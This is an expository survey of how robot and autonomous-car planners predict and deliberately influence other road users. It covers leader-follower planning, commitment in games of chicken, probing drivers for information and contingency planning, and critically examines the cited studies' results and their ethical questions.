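# Steering other agents through one's own actions: predictable responses and the risks of influence

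## How one agent's action can narrow another's response

When a car's lane is about to end and the lane beside it has no gap long enough, the car can merge only if another driver makes room. Whether a driver does so depends partly on whether the car waits, edges toward the line, or moves partway across it. Sadigh's *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* starts from much the same case, in which a car nudges into the destination lane and makes the cars there slow down. Sadigh objects to the common assumption in the automated driving industry that people are a sort of moving obstacle.

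In this literature, influence means changing what another agent does through one's own action. Engineers in robotics and automated driving have studied it closely because their machines act among people, and they have to quantify what those people are likely to do. The planner is the program that chooses the car's moves (papers often call it the ego agent or the robot), and the other agent is the person or machine whose behaviour it predicts. A planner that can predict how others will respond to each of its moves can choose a move partly to get a particular response, and researchers disagree about how it should use that ability.

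### Planning around a fixed forecast

In the usual design, called predict-then-plan, one module forecasts where everyone else will go, and a second looks for a path through that forecast. The forecast stays the same whatever the planner chooses, so the design leaves out the planner's influence on other agents. *Sparse Interacting Gaussian Processes* (2017) describes this as the architecture of nearly every crowd-navigation study before 2010. In *INTERACT*, Distelzweig, Look and colleagues (2026) still call prediction followed by planning the predominant order in modular driving systems.

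The merging car's planner forecasts that the cars in the next lane will hold their speed and spacing, so every path into that lane ends in a predicted collision. The car waits, and it keeps waiting because the forecast doesn't change. *Unfreezing the Robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) described this failure, now known as the frozen robot problem, for robots in crowds. Past a certain level of complexity, the planner judges every forward path unsafe, and the robot stops or makes pointless detours.

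Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, argues that sharper forecasts of people's movements can't, in general, keep a robot from freezing. Several groups worked on such forecasts because, without fresh observations, a person's predicted position spreads out with every second of lookahead, until the places people might be cover the floor. But suppose the planner knows exactly which path each person will take, and scores each robot path by its length plus penalties for hitting anyone. As more people enter a room of fixed size, their paths fill the floor and the robot's best remaining route gets steadily worse. Uncertainty adds to the problem, since each person then blocks more floor. So the robot freezes at some density even with perfect forecasts.

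In that argument, a "perfect" forecast fixes everyone's path before the robot has picked its own, but real walkers don't follow fixed paths. In Trautman's pedestrian recordings, a group walking shoulder to shoulder opens up when somebody comes the other way, so the room the robot needs appears only if the robot approaches.

Trautman, Ma and colleagues, in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, tested this in a university cafeteria at lunchtime. Over about three months a wheeled robot tried to cross six metres of floor between a buffet, a pizza station and a soda fountain, and the team collected 488 runs from around 800 attempts. Some runs used a planner that forecast each person independently of the robot. Others used planners that expected people and robot to make room for one another. (The robot's first body, a laptop and a camera on a low frame, was nearly invisible to patrons in a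 crowd, so the team gave it the bulk of a torso, a tablet for a face and a sun hat. Nobody makes room for a thing they haven't noticed.)

*Real Time Crowd Navigation From First Principles of Probability Theory*, by Trautman and Patel, reproduces a chart in which the non-cooperative planner was unsafe in 63% of 126 runs, against 19% of 108 for the better cooperative planner and 28% of 89 for a simpler one. The three-to-one ratio somewhat overstates the better cooperative planner's advantage, because the non-cooperative planner happened to meet denser crowds. The chart puts 58 of its runs in the four densest bands, against 21 for the better cooperative planner. Weighting the better cooperative planner's failure rates by the crowd densities that the non-cooperative planner met raises 19% to about 32%, and the advantage is then nearer two to one. That is still large, though some of the bands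 hold only two or three runs. Above 0.8 people per square metre, all the planners consistently failed. An operator also stayed within a few metres of the robot on every run, which the team thinks likely influenced the crowd.

### A separate forecast for each move

A planner can instead let its forecast depend on its plan. Its response model is its probability distribution over what the other agent will do. Predict-then-plan uses a single distribution, while action-conditioned prediction (called ego-conditioned in papers) computes a separate one for each move the planner might make. In *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction*, Tolstaya, Mahjourian and colleagues (2021) phrase the query as "If I take action X, what will agent B do?"

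Their neural network predicts vehicles' movements from the road and the recent motion of nearby vehicles. It can also take a planned trajectory for one car; without one, it gives an ordinary forecast. On more than 8 million pairs of vehicles from logged driving, supplying the plan cut the average error in the other vehicle's predicted position by about 10%. The "plan" in this test was the path the first car actually took, so the result shows that knowing one car's future helps predict another's. It does not show that the network can correctly predict how the other vehicle would respond to a move the first car never made.

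Researchers also measure influence by comparing forecasts. Tolstaya and colleagues compute how far the predicted distribution for B shifts when A's plan is known. *Interactive Autonomous Navigation with Internal State Inference and Interactivity Estimation* (2023) forecasts the surrounding traffic twice, once with the planner's car and once without it, and scores each vehicle by the difference. *An Information-Theoretic Approach for Estimating Scenario Generalization in Crowd Motion Prediction* (2022) uses entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty. In its illustration, a walker alone has four likely paths, and the neighbours' movements reduce these to two. If the paths are equally likely, entropy drops from 2 bits to 1.

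Response entropy applies the same measure to the planner's problem. It is the planner's uncertainty about the other agent's next move, given the planner's own move, in bits. Zero means a certain response. When the only question is whether a driver yields, and the chance of yielding is p, it equals

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

which peaks at 1 bit when p is one half.

Conditioning the forecast on the plan doesn't by itself produce good driving. Trautman warned against it for crowds, because a model in which everyone reacts to the robot's path assumes that the robot can control them, which would make it obnoxious and possibly dangerous. He preferred a joint forecast that treats the robot as one more member of the crowd, so that evidence of a person not giving way can outweigh the expectation that they will. Rhinehart, He and colleagues (2021) wrote in *Contingencies from Observations*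 that a planner makes underconfident plans if it ignores its influence and overconfident ones if it assumes control over everybody.

Both errors appear in simulations by Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues (2026), reported in *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions*. They tested five planners, all using the same prediction network, against simulated drivers who varied in how cooperative they were. One planned around a fixed forecast. Three conditioned the forecast on the car's plan in a limited way, for instance by keeping only the most likely response. The full version kept several possible responses for each candidate plan and updated their probabilities along the way.

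| Outcome in simulation | Predict-then-plan | Three limited conditioned planners | Full planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed merges, adjacent lane | 37.5% | 56–63% | 75% |
| Collisions, on-ramp merge | 10% | 15–25% | 0% |
| Deadlocks, unprotected left turn | 15% | 10–30% | 5% |

The limited planners merged more often than the fixed-forecast one but also crashed more often, and two of the three deadlocked more often in the left turn. The samples are tiny: Mustafa and colleagues report 20 runs per scenario, so one run changes a rate by five percentage points, though the merge rates only work out as fractions of 16.

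Results on nuPlan, a widely used driving benchmark built from real logs, give another reason not to consider predict-then-plan a beaten method. Distelzweig and colleagues observe that the strongest existing planners that reason about other vehicles assume those vehicles keep a constant velocity. Learned, reactive forecasts had not led to better driving. Part of the problem is that making a separate forecast for each candidate plan takes a lot of computation. The system Distelzweig and colleagues propose assumes that other drivers react much more to the intent a trajectory expresses than to its exact shape, so it can use one forecast for many similar plans. They report a new best result on nuPlan, with the largest gains in interactive scenarios.

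### A worked merge

In the merging example, the car's planner can't observe what type of driver is behind the gap, but it assumes that 70% of drivers are cooperative. Its response model gives the following chances of yielding (the numbers are illustrative).

| Planner's move | Cooperative driver yields | Other driver yields | Overall chance of yielding | Response entropy | Information about driver's type |
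|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Edge in | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.695 | 0.89 bits | 0.55 bits |
| Block the lane | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.08 bits | 0 bits |

If the car waits, the driver's response is a coin flip. It is also useless as evidence, because both types flip the same coin.

If the car edges in, the overall chance of yielding is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.695, which has an entropy of 0.89 bits, barely below the coin flip's 1 bit. But most of this uncertainty comes from not knowing the driver's type. The response entropy would be 0.29 bits for a driver known to be cooperative and 0.47 bits for one known to be uncooperative, for a weighted average of 0.34. The planner therefore learns 0.89 − 0.34 = 0.55 bits about the type from the response, out of the 0.88 bits of uncertainty it began with. A driver who yields is now 96% likely to be cooperative,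 and a driver who doesn't is only 11% likely to be.

If the car blocks the lane, nearly all drivers yield, and response entropy falls to 0.08 bits. The planner learns almost nothing about whether a driver is cooperative or stubborn, since both kinds brake for a car that is already across their path.

Edging in therefore reveals the most about the driver, while blocking the lane produces the most predictable response. A planner built to minimise response entropy would block every time. One built to learn about the driver would edge in, even though the entropy of the response is about 0.89 bits, close to the 1 bit of a coin toss. What it learns makes the driver's next response easier to predict. If the driver's type stays fixed and the car edges forward again, with each type as likely to yield as before, the entropy of the second response is about 0.51 bits on average.

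Low entropy also doesn't guarantee a good outcome. If both types refused with probability 0.99, response entropy would be the same 0.08 bits, but the car would be stuck. Even when drivers almost always yield to a blocked lane, the one in a hundred who doesn't may hit the car. A planner has to weigh the consequences of each response as well as its probability.

### Three routes to a predictable response

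A planner can gain certainty by learning what the other agent is like. When a car edges in, the other driver can still choose how to respond, and because different types of driver choose differently, the choice reveals the driver's type. Rhinehart and colleagues describe the same manoeuvre in an unprotected left turn, where the car enters the intersection to see whether the oncoming driver will yield, and then turns or waits accordingly.

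An agent can also become more certain of another agent's response by changing that agent's incentives or options. Blocking the lane, for example, means the driver must yield or crash, so the agent can expect the driver to yield without learning anything more about the driver's character.

Papers don't always distinguish these cases. Mustafa and colleagues explain that their planner lowers its estimated risk by favouring moves that clarify other drivers' intentions. They give the example of assertively occupying a lane to get another driver to yield clearly. This could belong in the second or third row of the table, depending on how much choice the other driver has left. Entropy falls in both cases, but they differ in whether different types of driver would still have responded differently.

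The remaining way to narrow another agent's response is to be easy to read, so that the other agent settles on one. This works by first reducing the other agent's uncertainty about the planner. A driver who can't tell whether the car alongside will move into the gap may brake, hesitate and speed up again, and the planner then has to predict that hesitation. *Generating Plans that Predict Themselves* (2018) formalises one version of this idea as a t-predictable plan, whose first t actions make the rest as easy as possible to predict. In a route-planning task, the plan for an observer who will see two actions starts with a move that looks irrational, but the two actions together make the rest of the route as clear as it can be. *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (2017) reports online and in-person user studies suggesting that people coordinate more easily with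 robots that plan this way.

*Predictable Reinforcement Learning Dynamics through Entropy Rate Minimization* (2023) presents a related method that trains agents to follow simpler, more regular trajectories, and reports near-optimal rewards in several robotics and driving tasks. It measures how predictable the trained agent is, but not whether others respond more predictably to it. Legibility also doesn't guarantee the response the planner wants. For example, a driver who can see that the car is going to wait may firmly decide to drive past.

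These routes lead to rival views about how a planner should use its influence. One is that it should move first and count on the other agent to adapt, as the leader does in a leader-follower game. Another is that it should probe, acting so that the response reveals what the other agent wants. A third is that it should settle the other agent into a steady strategy over many encounters. By contrast, *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2022) compares a leader-follower car with versions designed to stay unpredictable, on the view that influencing a person repeatedly requires keeping them unsure what the car will do. The most cautious view is that the planner should use influence only when it has a safe fallback in case the other agent doesn't respond as predicted. All of these views are open to the objection that some influence amounts to manipulation or coercion.

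## The case for moving first

A merging car that blocks the lane can no longer easily drop back behind the other driver. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that giving up options in this way can be a source of strength. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he asks which of two dynamite trucks backs up when they meet on a road wide enough for one. If one driver can show that backing up has become impossible, the other must either back up or accept an outcome they both dread. Schelling called this kind of move a commitment. It works only if the other side learns of it in time and believes it.

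### A game of chicken

Suppose a car and a human driver reach the same gap together, and each can go or yield. The payoffs below are illustrative, and the car's payoff is listed first.

| | Driver goes | Driver yields |
|---|---|---|
| **Car goes** | −10, −10 | 2, 0 |
| **Car yields** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Each side wants to do the opposite of what the other does, and nothing in the payoffs tells them who should go. If neither can signal anything, the game has a symmetric solution called the mixed equilibrium, in which each side goes just often enough to leave the other indifferent. Let q be the chance that the driver goes. The car then expects

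- from going: −10q + 2(1 − q) = 2 − 12q
- from yielding: 0q + 1(1 − q) = 1 − q

These are equal when q = 1/11, and by symmetry the car also goes with probability 1/11. Each side's expected payoff is 10/11, or about 0.91. Both yield in 83% of encounters, and they crash in 1 out of 121.

If the car visibly commits to going before the driver chooses, the driver can crash for −10 or yield for 0, so yielding is the best response. The car then gets 2. The driver is worse off than in the mixed equilibrium, which raises a moral question about using such commitments. But the combined payoff rises from 1.82 to 2, entirely because crashes no longer happen, so part of the case for moving first is that it is safer.

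The driver may go anyway, through inattention or stubbornness. If that happens with probability e, the car's expected payoff from committing is 2 − 12e, which exceeds the mixed equilibrium payoff of 10/11 only if e is below 1/11. This is the same 1/11 as before, because going and yielding are worth the same to the car when the driver goes with that frequency.

Worse crashes make the condition stricter. If the loss from a crash is C instead of 10, the threshold is 1/(C + 1), so for a loss of 1,000, the chance that the driver doesn't yield must be below 1 in 1,001. A worse crash also gives an attentive driver more reason to yield, which helps the car, but it doesn't change the behavior of a driver who is looking at a phone.

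A leader can also commit to yielding. That gives the driver 2 and the car 0, and it ends the uncertainty just as well.

### From a commitment to a driving planner

The chicken example has two moves, and everyone knows the payoffs. A real car controls its steering and acceleration continuously, and it has to estimate what the other driver wants. *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) turns the leader's reasoning into a planner for this setting. Sadigh's doctoral thesis, *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (2017), explains the method in detail.

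The thesis first considers a full two-player game in which neither side knows the other's reward, but rejects it because solving such a game takes far too much computation and people don't solve games in everyday tasks. A game can also have several equilibria, with no rule for choosing among them. The planner therefore makes the car the leader and assumes that the driver takes the car's plan as given and best-responds to it, without trying to influence the car in return.

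Before any of this can work, the planner needs the driver's reward. Sadigh writes it as a weighted sum of features: distance from the road's edges, distance from the middle of the lane, speed relative to the limit, heading, and closeness to other cars. Inverse reinforcement learning, a method that works backwards from behaviour to the reward behind it, then finds the weights. It assumes that a driver is exponentially more likely to choose a trajectory with a higher reward,

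P(driver's trajectory) ∝ exp(driver's reward for that trajectory),

and it picks the weights that make the recorded driving most likely. The recordings came from a single person, who drove in a simulator among autonomous cars on fixed routes. The planner in effect treats everybody it meets as a copy of that person.

With the reward in hand, the planner can compute the driver's best response to any candidate plan. If x is the current state of the road, u_R the car's planned controls over the next few moments and u_H the driver's, the predicted response is

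u_H*(x, u_R) = the u_H that maximises R_H(x, u_R, u_H),

where R_H is the driver's learned reward. The car then chooses its own plan by maximising its own reward R_R with this response substituted in:

u_R* = the u_R that maximises R_R(x, u_R, u_H*(x, u_R)).

One optimisation sits inside another, and running the inner one afresh for every small change of plan would be slow. The planner instead computes how the best response shifts when the plan shifts a little. At the driver's optimum the slope of R_H with respect to u_H is zero, and it has to stay zero as the plan changes. Differentiating that condition gives

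∂u_H*/∂u_R = −[∂²R_H/∂u_H²]⁻¹ · ∂²R_H/∂u_H∂u_R.

An invented example illustrates this quantity. The car moves m metres into the driver's space, and the driver drops back d metres. The driver minimises the sum of two penalties, d² for dropping back and k(m − d)² for being short of room, where k is how much the driver cares about keeping clear. The best response is d = km/(1 + k). A careful driver with k = 9 drops back 0.9 metres for every metre the car takes, while a careless one with k = 1/9 drops back 0.1. The planner multiplies this rate by how much the driver's movement affects the car's reward, and adds the result to the direct effect of the car's move. A predict-then-plan design in effect sets the rate to zero.

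The car carries out only the first step of the plan it has chosen. Then it observes the road again and repeats the calculation. Engineers call this model predictive control.

The procedure assumes that the driver knows the car's plan and can choose the best response to it, but the car doesn't announce its plan. Sadigh justifies the assumption by arguing that the planning horizon is short enough for people to extrapolate what the car is about to do. This is plausible when the car is already halfway across a lane marking, but less so when it has planned to cross and hasn't started.

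### Simulated drivers and ten real ones

Sadigh and her colleagues first tested the planner on simulated drivers who followed the learned reward exactly. They gave the car a reward for driving well, plus a term for the reaction they wanted from the other driver, and let the optimisation work out how to get it. When the extra term penalised the driver's speed, the car merged in front of the driver, because the planner predicted that the driver would brake. When the term favoured the driver being to one side, the car straddled two lanes so that the driver would move into the third. To get the driver to go first at an intersection, the car backed up slightly, though nobody had programmed that as a signal. In that case the car used its position as leader to give way, which benefited the driver.

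The same planner can influence a driver without being instructed to. A poster by Sadigh and colleagues contrasts two cars changing lanes. One treats the driver as a moving obstacle and merges behind. The other predicts that the driver will brake, and it merges ahead because influencing the driver is the quicker way to its goal.

The thesis reports a test with ten people, all with at least two years' driving experience. They drove with a steering wheel and pedals in a simulator that shows the road from above. In the control condition the car's reward covered only its own driving, and in the experimental condition it also included the extra term.

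All three effects appeared. In the first scenario, participants' squared speed was significantly lower when the car's goal was to slow them down (F(1, 160) = 228.54, p < 0.0001). In the second, participants ended up further to the left when the goal was to move them left (p < 0.0001) and further to the right when it was to move them right (p < 0.001). In the third, significantly more participants crossed the intersection first (χ² = 106.41, p < 0.0001). Participants didn't react exactly as the model predicted, but on average their behavior changed in the intended direction.

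The study's very low p-values come from repeated measurements of only ten people, so they are good evidence that these participants reacted but much weaker evidence about drivers in general. People may also yield less readily in a simulator than on a real road, because a simulated crash has almost no consequences.

The study compared a car designed to get a reaction from drivers with a car that wasn't, so it shows that the planner can produce a reaction its designers choose. Sceptics might have doubted this part of the case most. The comparison doesn't show that moving first gets a car to its destination sooner among real drivers. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018) does report that a car planning this way is more efficient than one that treats the person as a moving obstacle. In her later overview, Sadigh describes the resulting behaviour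 as more assertive, more efficient and in many settings safer.

The thesis acknowledges that this approach is far from ready for real roads and needs more emphasis on safety, a longer planning horizon and a model that allows for different kinds of driver. It calls the restriction to a single human driver an even bigger limitation, because it isn't clear how to set up the problem when several people are reacting to the car and to each other.

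### Leading a whole road

In the chicken game, the leader wins at the follower's expense. This need not happen when the leader's aim also benefits the follower, as less congestion would. *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People* (Lazar, Chandrasekher and colleagues, 2018) applies the 2016 planner to reducing congestion.

Autonomous cars can follow one another closely in a group called a platoon, but they need the longer human gap when the car in front has a human driver. A road therefore holds more cars if the autonomous ones are next to each other. Suppose a fraction α of the cars is autonomous, each car has length L, the normal gap is h and the platoon gap is g. If the cars arrive in random order, two autonomous cars follow one another with probability α², so the average space per car is

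L + h − α²(h − g).

If all the autonomous cars are together, nearly every one of them gets the short gap, and the average falls to

L + h − α(h − g).

Lazar and colleagues give a realistic case with L = 4, h = 30 and g = 11. Taking these as metres, and with half the cars autonomous, each car takes up an average of 29.25 metres in random order and 24.5 metres in the best order. The best order therefore fits about 41 cars in a kilometre of lane instead of 34, a gain of 19%. They prove that the gain can never exceed a factor of two, and with these lengths it can't exceed about 20% for any mix of cars. Under a standard formula for traffic delay, 20% more capacity cuts the delay due to congestion by about half.

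The autonomous cars influence human drivers to get the cars into that order. They first move to their assigned lanes, and where a gap is too short they merge anyway, relying on the driver behind to slow down. Next they clear human drivers out of the lanes reserved for autonomous cars. An autonomous car with a human driver behind it tries to get that driver to move one lane to the right, for instance by slowing down and waiting for the driver to become impatient. Finally, in the one lane that still has both kinds of car, the autonomous cars swap places until they form platoons.

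Lazar and colleagues write that optimising the autonomous car's reward "can implicitly manipulate the actions of the human-driven car", and they italicise "manipulate". They don't discuss whether drivers would object, though a driver stuck behind a deliberately slow car might well wonder why it is going slowly. In this scheme, the driver who changes lanes has no say in the exchange but does get a share of the benefit, which is more than the follower gets in chicken.

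Lazar and colleagues tested the scheme on a simulated two-lane road with 20 vehicles. In most runs, capacity was between the level for random order and the theoretical best. A few runs exceeded the theoretical best because the formula is only accurate for a large number of vehicles. Capacity was closer to the theoretical best when few of the cars were autonomous. With many autonomous cars, it dropped toward the random level, which they attribute to each car planning separately and considering only one other vehicle.

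The drivers were simulated and maximised the kind of reward that the planner attributes to people, so they were built to respond much as the planner expected. Lazar and colleagues warn that differences between real people could greatly affect performance. The 20% bound also doesn't isolate the effect of influence. Part of the gain comes from autonomous cars gathering in the same lanes, and they could do some of that by waiting for ordinary gaps.

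Sadigh's overview also applies the leader's position to the choice of route. A central planner picks routes for the autonomous cars, and human drivers then selfishly take whichever road is quickest for them. If the planner sends some autonomous cars down a longer road, total delay can fall. Sadigh reports that in traffic simulations, the average delay in the best equilibrium with altruistic autonomous cars was a quarter of that in the worst selfish equilibrium. The comparison is generous because it uses the worst equilibrium as its baseline. Still, this kind of influence only requires human drivers to keep preferring the faster road.

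### Drivers who don't accept the follower's role

All these planners assume that people will follow, but a driver can also try to lead. Someone who has learned that autonomous cars always brake rather than crash can drive straight at the gap. The car then has the choice it meant to impose on the driver, between −10 for crashing and 0 for yielding, so it yields.

Sadigh's planner is exposed to this because its reward penalises collisions and it replans at every step. When another driver keeps coming, its reward favours backing off, whatever it planned a moment earlier. Replanning makes the car safer, but it also keeps the car from committing in Schelling's sense. The thesis concedes that its model of people, who respond to the car but never try to influence it, would not work well in adversarial situations, but argues that most everyday driving isn't adversarial.

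One way to discourage bullying is to punish it. In a repeated game, the threat of later punishment can keep both sides cooperating, but punishing usually hurts the punisher too. Cooper, Littman and colleagues (2019) propose a "Stackelberg punishment". Of the behaviours that punish the other player enough, it is the one that gives the punisher the highest score, assuming the other player best-responds. They apply it in an experiment with a virtual autonomous car and human participants.

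In the chicken example, a driver who bullies a yielding car gets 2 instead of 1. Getting 0 instead of 1 in one later encounter would cancel that gain, if the driver cares equally about both encounters. On public roads the same car and driver may never meet again, so a lone car has little to threaten the driver with. A fleet whose cars all behave alike could pose a stronger threat, but drivers who meet such cars repeatedly may still learn to resist them.

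*Planning Persuasive Trajectories Based on a Leader-Follower Game Model* (He, Dong and Li, 2025) answers the objection differently. It drops the assumption that the driver is a follower and treats the driver's current role as one that may change.

In this model, a leader expects the other side to yield and plans accordingly, while a follower cautiously picks the action whose worst possible outcome is least bad. A conflict arises when both sides act as leaders. The driver watches how the car moves, estimates whether it is acting as a leader or a follower, and tends to switch to the opposite role. The driver's willingness to switch is a number from 0 (never switches) to 1 (always switches when the car seems to have the same role).

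The car can't observe the driver's role, so it keeps a probability for each possible role and updates these probabilities as the driver moves. It plans in two stages, and assumes that the driver keeps the present role during the first. It then predicts what the driver will have concluded from the car's movements by the end of that stage, and how likely the driver is to switch roles. With two possible roles in each stage, there are four possible futures. The car chooses the trajectory with the best average result over these futures, considering only trajectories with at least a 98% predicted chance of staying at a safe distance. A trajectory that makes the car look like a leader can give a better result, because it raises the chance that the driver becomes a follower.

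He and colleagues tested the planner at a simulated intersection of two single-lane roads. Both vehicles started about 20 metres from where their paths cross, travelling at around 4 metres per second, and the one that reached the entrance line first had the right of way. The table gives the share of 1,000 runs in which the car reached the line first. For comparison, the first row shows a car that also used the leader-follower game but did not plan to change the driver's role.

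| Car's planner | Driver's willingness to switch: actual / assumed by the car | Car first, driver starts as leader | Car first, driver starts as follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| No persuasion | 1.00 / not used | 0.0% | 97.9% |
| Persuasive | 1.00 / 1.00 | 87.8% | 96.4% |
| Persuasive | 0.30 / 1.00 | 78.1% | 96.6% |
| Persuasive | 1.00 / 0.98 | 78.9% | 96.4% |
| Persuasive | 1.00 / 0.95 | 0.0% | 38.9% |
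| Persuasive | 1.00 / 0.70 | 0.0% | 1.2% |

The first two rows show the main result. When the other driver started out intending to go first, the car never won the right of way without persuasion, but won it nearly nine times in ten with persuasion. No run under any setting ended in a collision or broke the safety distance.

The sudden drop between 0.98 and 0.95 comes from the safety rule, as He and colleagues acknowledge, which tolerates a 2% predicted chance of trouble. A car that estimates a 5% chance that the driver won't switch therefore gives way, even though this particular driver would have switched every time. In the chicken game, 2% is the break-even point when the penalty for a crash is 49, so the planner is applying Schelling's logic with a fairly severe crash. A small error in the car's estimate of the driver decides whether the car leads.

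The third row is weak evidence that the planner copes with stubborn drivers, because those drivers weren't very stubborn. The willingness of 0.30 applies each time the driver reconsiders, so a driver who reconsiders five times while the car still looks like a leader has an 83% chance of switching at least once. The simulated driver also used the same leader-follower model that the car used to predict it, and differed from the car's assumptions only in its willingness to switch.

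In every reported setting, the simulated driver had some willingness to give way. The simulations therefore leave out the driver the objection is about, who will never give way to an autonomous car. He and colleagues list trials with people and comparisons with planners that don't try to persuade as future work.

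## The case for acting to reveal what the other agent wants

A planner that moves first relies on its estimate of the other agent being right, and a small doubt about that estimate was enough to make the persuasive car give way. A planner can often settle such a doubt before it commits, through what engineers call probing. It makes a small, reversible move that different kinds of drivers respond to differently, then decides what to do once it has seen the response.

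### A reward for information

Later work on probing builds on or competes with a planner by Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*. It keeps the best-response model of the leader-follower car and adds a hidden variable, φ, for the driver's internal state, such as attentive or distracted. The planner holds a belief b(φ), a probability for each state, and updates it with Bayes' rule whenever the driver acts:

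new b(φ) ∝ old b(φ) × P(driver's action | road, car's plan, φ).

As in the leader-follower model, a driver in state φ is exponentially more likely to choose an action with a higher reward for that state. The planner then earns a reward at each step for the drop in the entropy H of its belief:

information reward = H(b_t) − H(b_{t+1}).

Over a plan of N steps, the intermediate terms cancel and leave H(b_0) − H(b_N). The planner can't change its starting uncertainty, so it looks for the plan it expects to leave it least uncertain at the end. To score a candidate plan, it computes how each type of driver would respond and what it would then believe, and averages the results over its current belief. In the merging example, edging in scores 0.55 bits, while waiting and blocking the lane both score zero.

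A car rewarded only for gaining information would be dangerous, so Sadigh and colleagues add an ordinary driving reward, which includes avoiding collisions. They multiply this reward by λ, a number chosen by experiment that sets how much good driving the car will give up for a given amount of information.

Simulations of three scenarios compared this active car with a passive one, which optimised only for avoiding collisions and updated its belief about the driver from whatever it happened to see. On the highway, the passive car stayed in its lane, while the active car nudged into the driver's lane. With the driver behind it, the active car braked to see whether the driver slowed down, and at an intersection it inched forward. The active car's belief was more accurate in all three scenarios, and the passive car sometimes mistook distracted drivers for attentive ones or the reverse.

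In a user study, Sadigh and colleagues let real drivers pay attention or distracted them with cellphones. They report that active information gathering again identified the driver's internal state significantly more accurately than passive estimation. They don't claim that the car drives better overall as a result.

The passive car was also a weak baseline. It had no reason to go near the other driver, so it observed little that could distinguish an attentive driver from a distracted one. A car that needed to merge would have collected some of the same evidence while merging, even without a reward for gathering information.

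The model of the distracted driver captures distraction only crudely. Sadigh and colleagues learned a generic driver's reward from simulator recordings, then lowered the weight on avoiding collisions by hand. The resulting driver knows the car's plan but cares less about hitting it, whereas someone reading a text message cares about a collision but doesn't see the car, and may brake late and hard on looking up. Braking in front of a driver to test for distraction is also most dangerous when the driver is distracted. The collision term in the car's reward limits this danger only as far as the driver model is right, and the team leaves open how willing people are to accept being probed.

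### What an answer is worth

Entropy measures how much the planner learns, but some of what it learns makes no difference to what it should do. Suppose that in the merging example the car can merge fully, give up the gap, or edge in and then choose. Merging is worth 2 if the driver is cooperative and costs L if the driver isn't, and giving up is worth 0. As before, 70% of drivers are cooperative, 95% of these yield when the car edges in, and 10% of the others do. Edging in is free. (The payoffs are again illustrative.)

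| Loss L with an uncooperative driver | Merge at once | Give up | Edge in, then choose | Information from edging in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 0 | 1.30 | 0.55 bits |
| 10 | −1.60 | 0 | 1.03 | 0.55 bits |
| 100 | −28.60 | 0 | 0 | 0.55 bits |

When the loss is 10, merging at once has an expected value of 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 10 = −1.6, so without a probe the car should give up. If it edges in first, it can merge when the driver yields and give up otherwise. The probability that the driver is cooperative and yields is 0.665, and the probability that the driver is uncooperative and yields is 0.03, so this plan has an expected value of 0.665 × 2 − 0.03 × 10 = 1.03. All of this gain comes from the car being able to choose its action based on the driver's response.

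When the loss is 100, edging in reveals just as much but has no value. Even after a driver yields, there is about a 4% chance that the driver is uncooperative, which is too high for a loss that large, so the car gives up however the driver responds. A planner with a reward for information would still edge in unless the driving reward outweighed that reward. With these numbers, the driver's response can change the car's decision only if the loss L is between about 0.26 and 44.

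Dual control gets this right by planning over future beliefs. The name comes from control engineering, where an action both moves the system and generates information about it. For each move, the planner works out what responses might follow, what it would believe after each, and what it would then do. Information has value in this calculation exactly when it leads to a better later choice, so the designer doesn't have to set a λ. Mustafa and colleagues distinguish implicit versions, in which the planning itself balances learning and progress, from methods that need an explicit information term.

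The calculation grows very quickly, because every possible response leads to a new belief, and each belief needs its own best plan. Sadigh and colleagues first stated their problem in this general form, as a partially observable Markov decision process (a planning problem in which part of the situation is hidden), but they could not solve it in a reasonable time, so they replaced it with the reward for information. Dual-control planners therefore tend to represent other agents with simple models that have a few adjustable parameters. Mustafa and colleagues object that such models miss much of the variety in real driving.

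### Planning for an answer that is on its way

Some uncertainty about what another agent will do resolves itself. When a pedestrian in the middle of the road has just looked back over one shoulder, an approaching driver can't tell whether they will carry on to the right or turn round, but will know within a second or two. *Contingency Games for Multi-Agent Interaction* (Peters, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2023) describes three ways to drive in the meantime. A gambler picks the likelier direction and steers for the other side of the road. A very cautious driver brakes to a halt. An experienced driver slows down but keeps going, on a path that can continue safely whichever way the pedestrian goes.

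A contingency game formalises the experienced driver's plan. The planner has a list of possible intentions θ and a belief b(θ), and it prepares one trajectory for each intention. It minimises its expected cost,

Σ_θ b(θ) × cost(own trajectory for θ, other agent's trajectory for θ),

with the condition that its trajectories share the same controls until a moment called the branching time. Up to then the belief stays fixed. From then on the planner assumes that it knows the true intention. The plan looks like a tree with a trunk and one branch per intention.

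For each intention, the game includes a version of the pedestrian who plans by minimising their own cost function, taking into account the car's trajectory for that intention. The solution is an equilibrium, a set of plans in which neither side can do better by changing only its own plan, so the car doesn't have a leader's advantage of committing first.

Setting the branching time to either extreme gives one of two older designs. If the plan branches immediately, it has no trunk, and the car has to pick one intention and act as if that intention were certain. If the plan branches only at its end, the car expects to learn nothing along the way and must find a single trajectory that suits every intention, so it slows down sharply for the pedestrian because both sides of the road look blocked.

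Peters and colleagues estimate the branching time from the previous solution. For each intention, they assume the other agent follows the predicted path exactly and check how soon the belief would become certain enough. With two intentions, their threshold corresponds to being about 96% sure. They tested the planner on the pedestrian and on a highway overtaking task, starting the other agents from 70 different positions and varying how closely people followed the predicted paths.

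Planners that relied on a single prediction failed significantly more often than the others, whose failure rates all stayed below 1%. Of these safer planners, the contingency game with an estimated branching time had lower costs than the planner built on the assumption that it would learn nothing. An unrealistic version given the true branching time in advance did even better, so a more accurate estimate would help. The simulated people acted according to solutions of the same kind of game that the planner was solving, with their true intention filled in. The tests therefore show that planning to learn a person's intention helps when the true intention is among those the planner considers and its model of people is roughly right.

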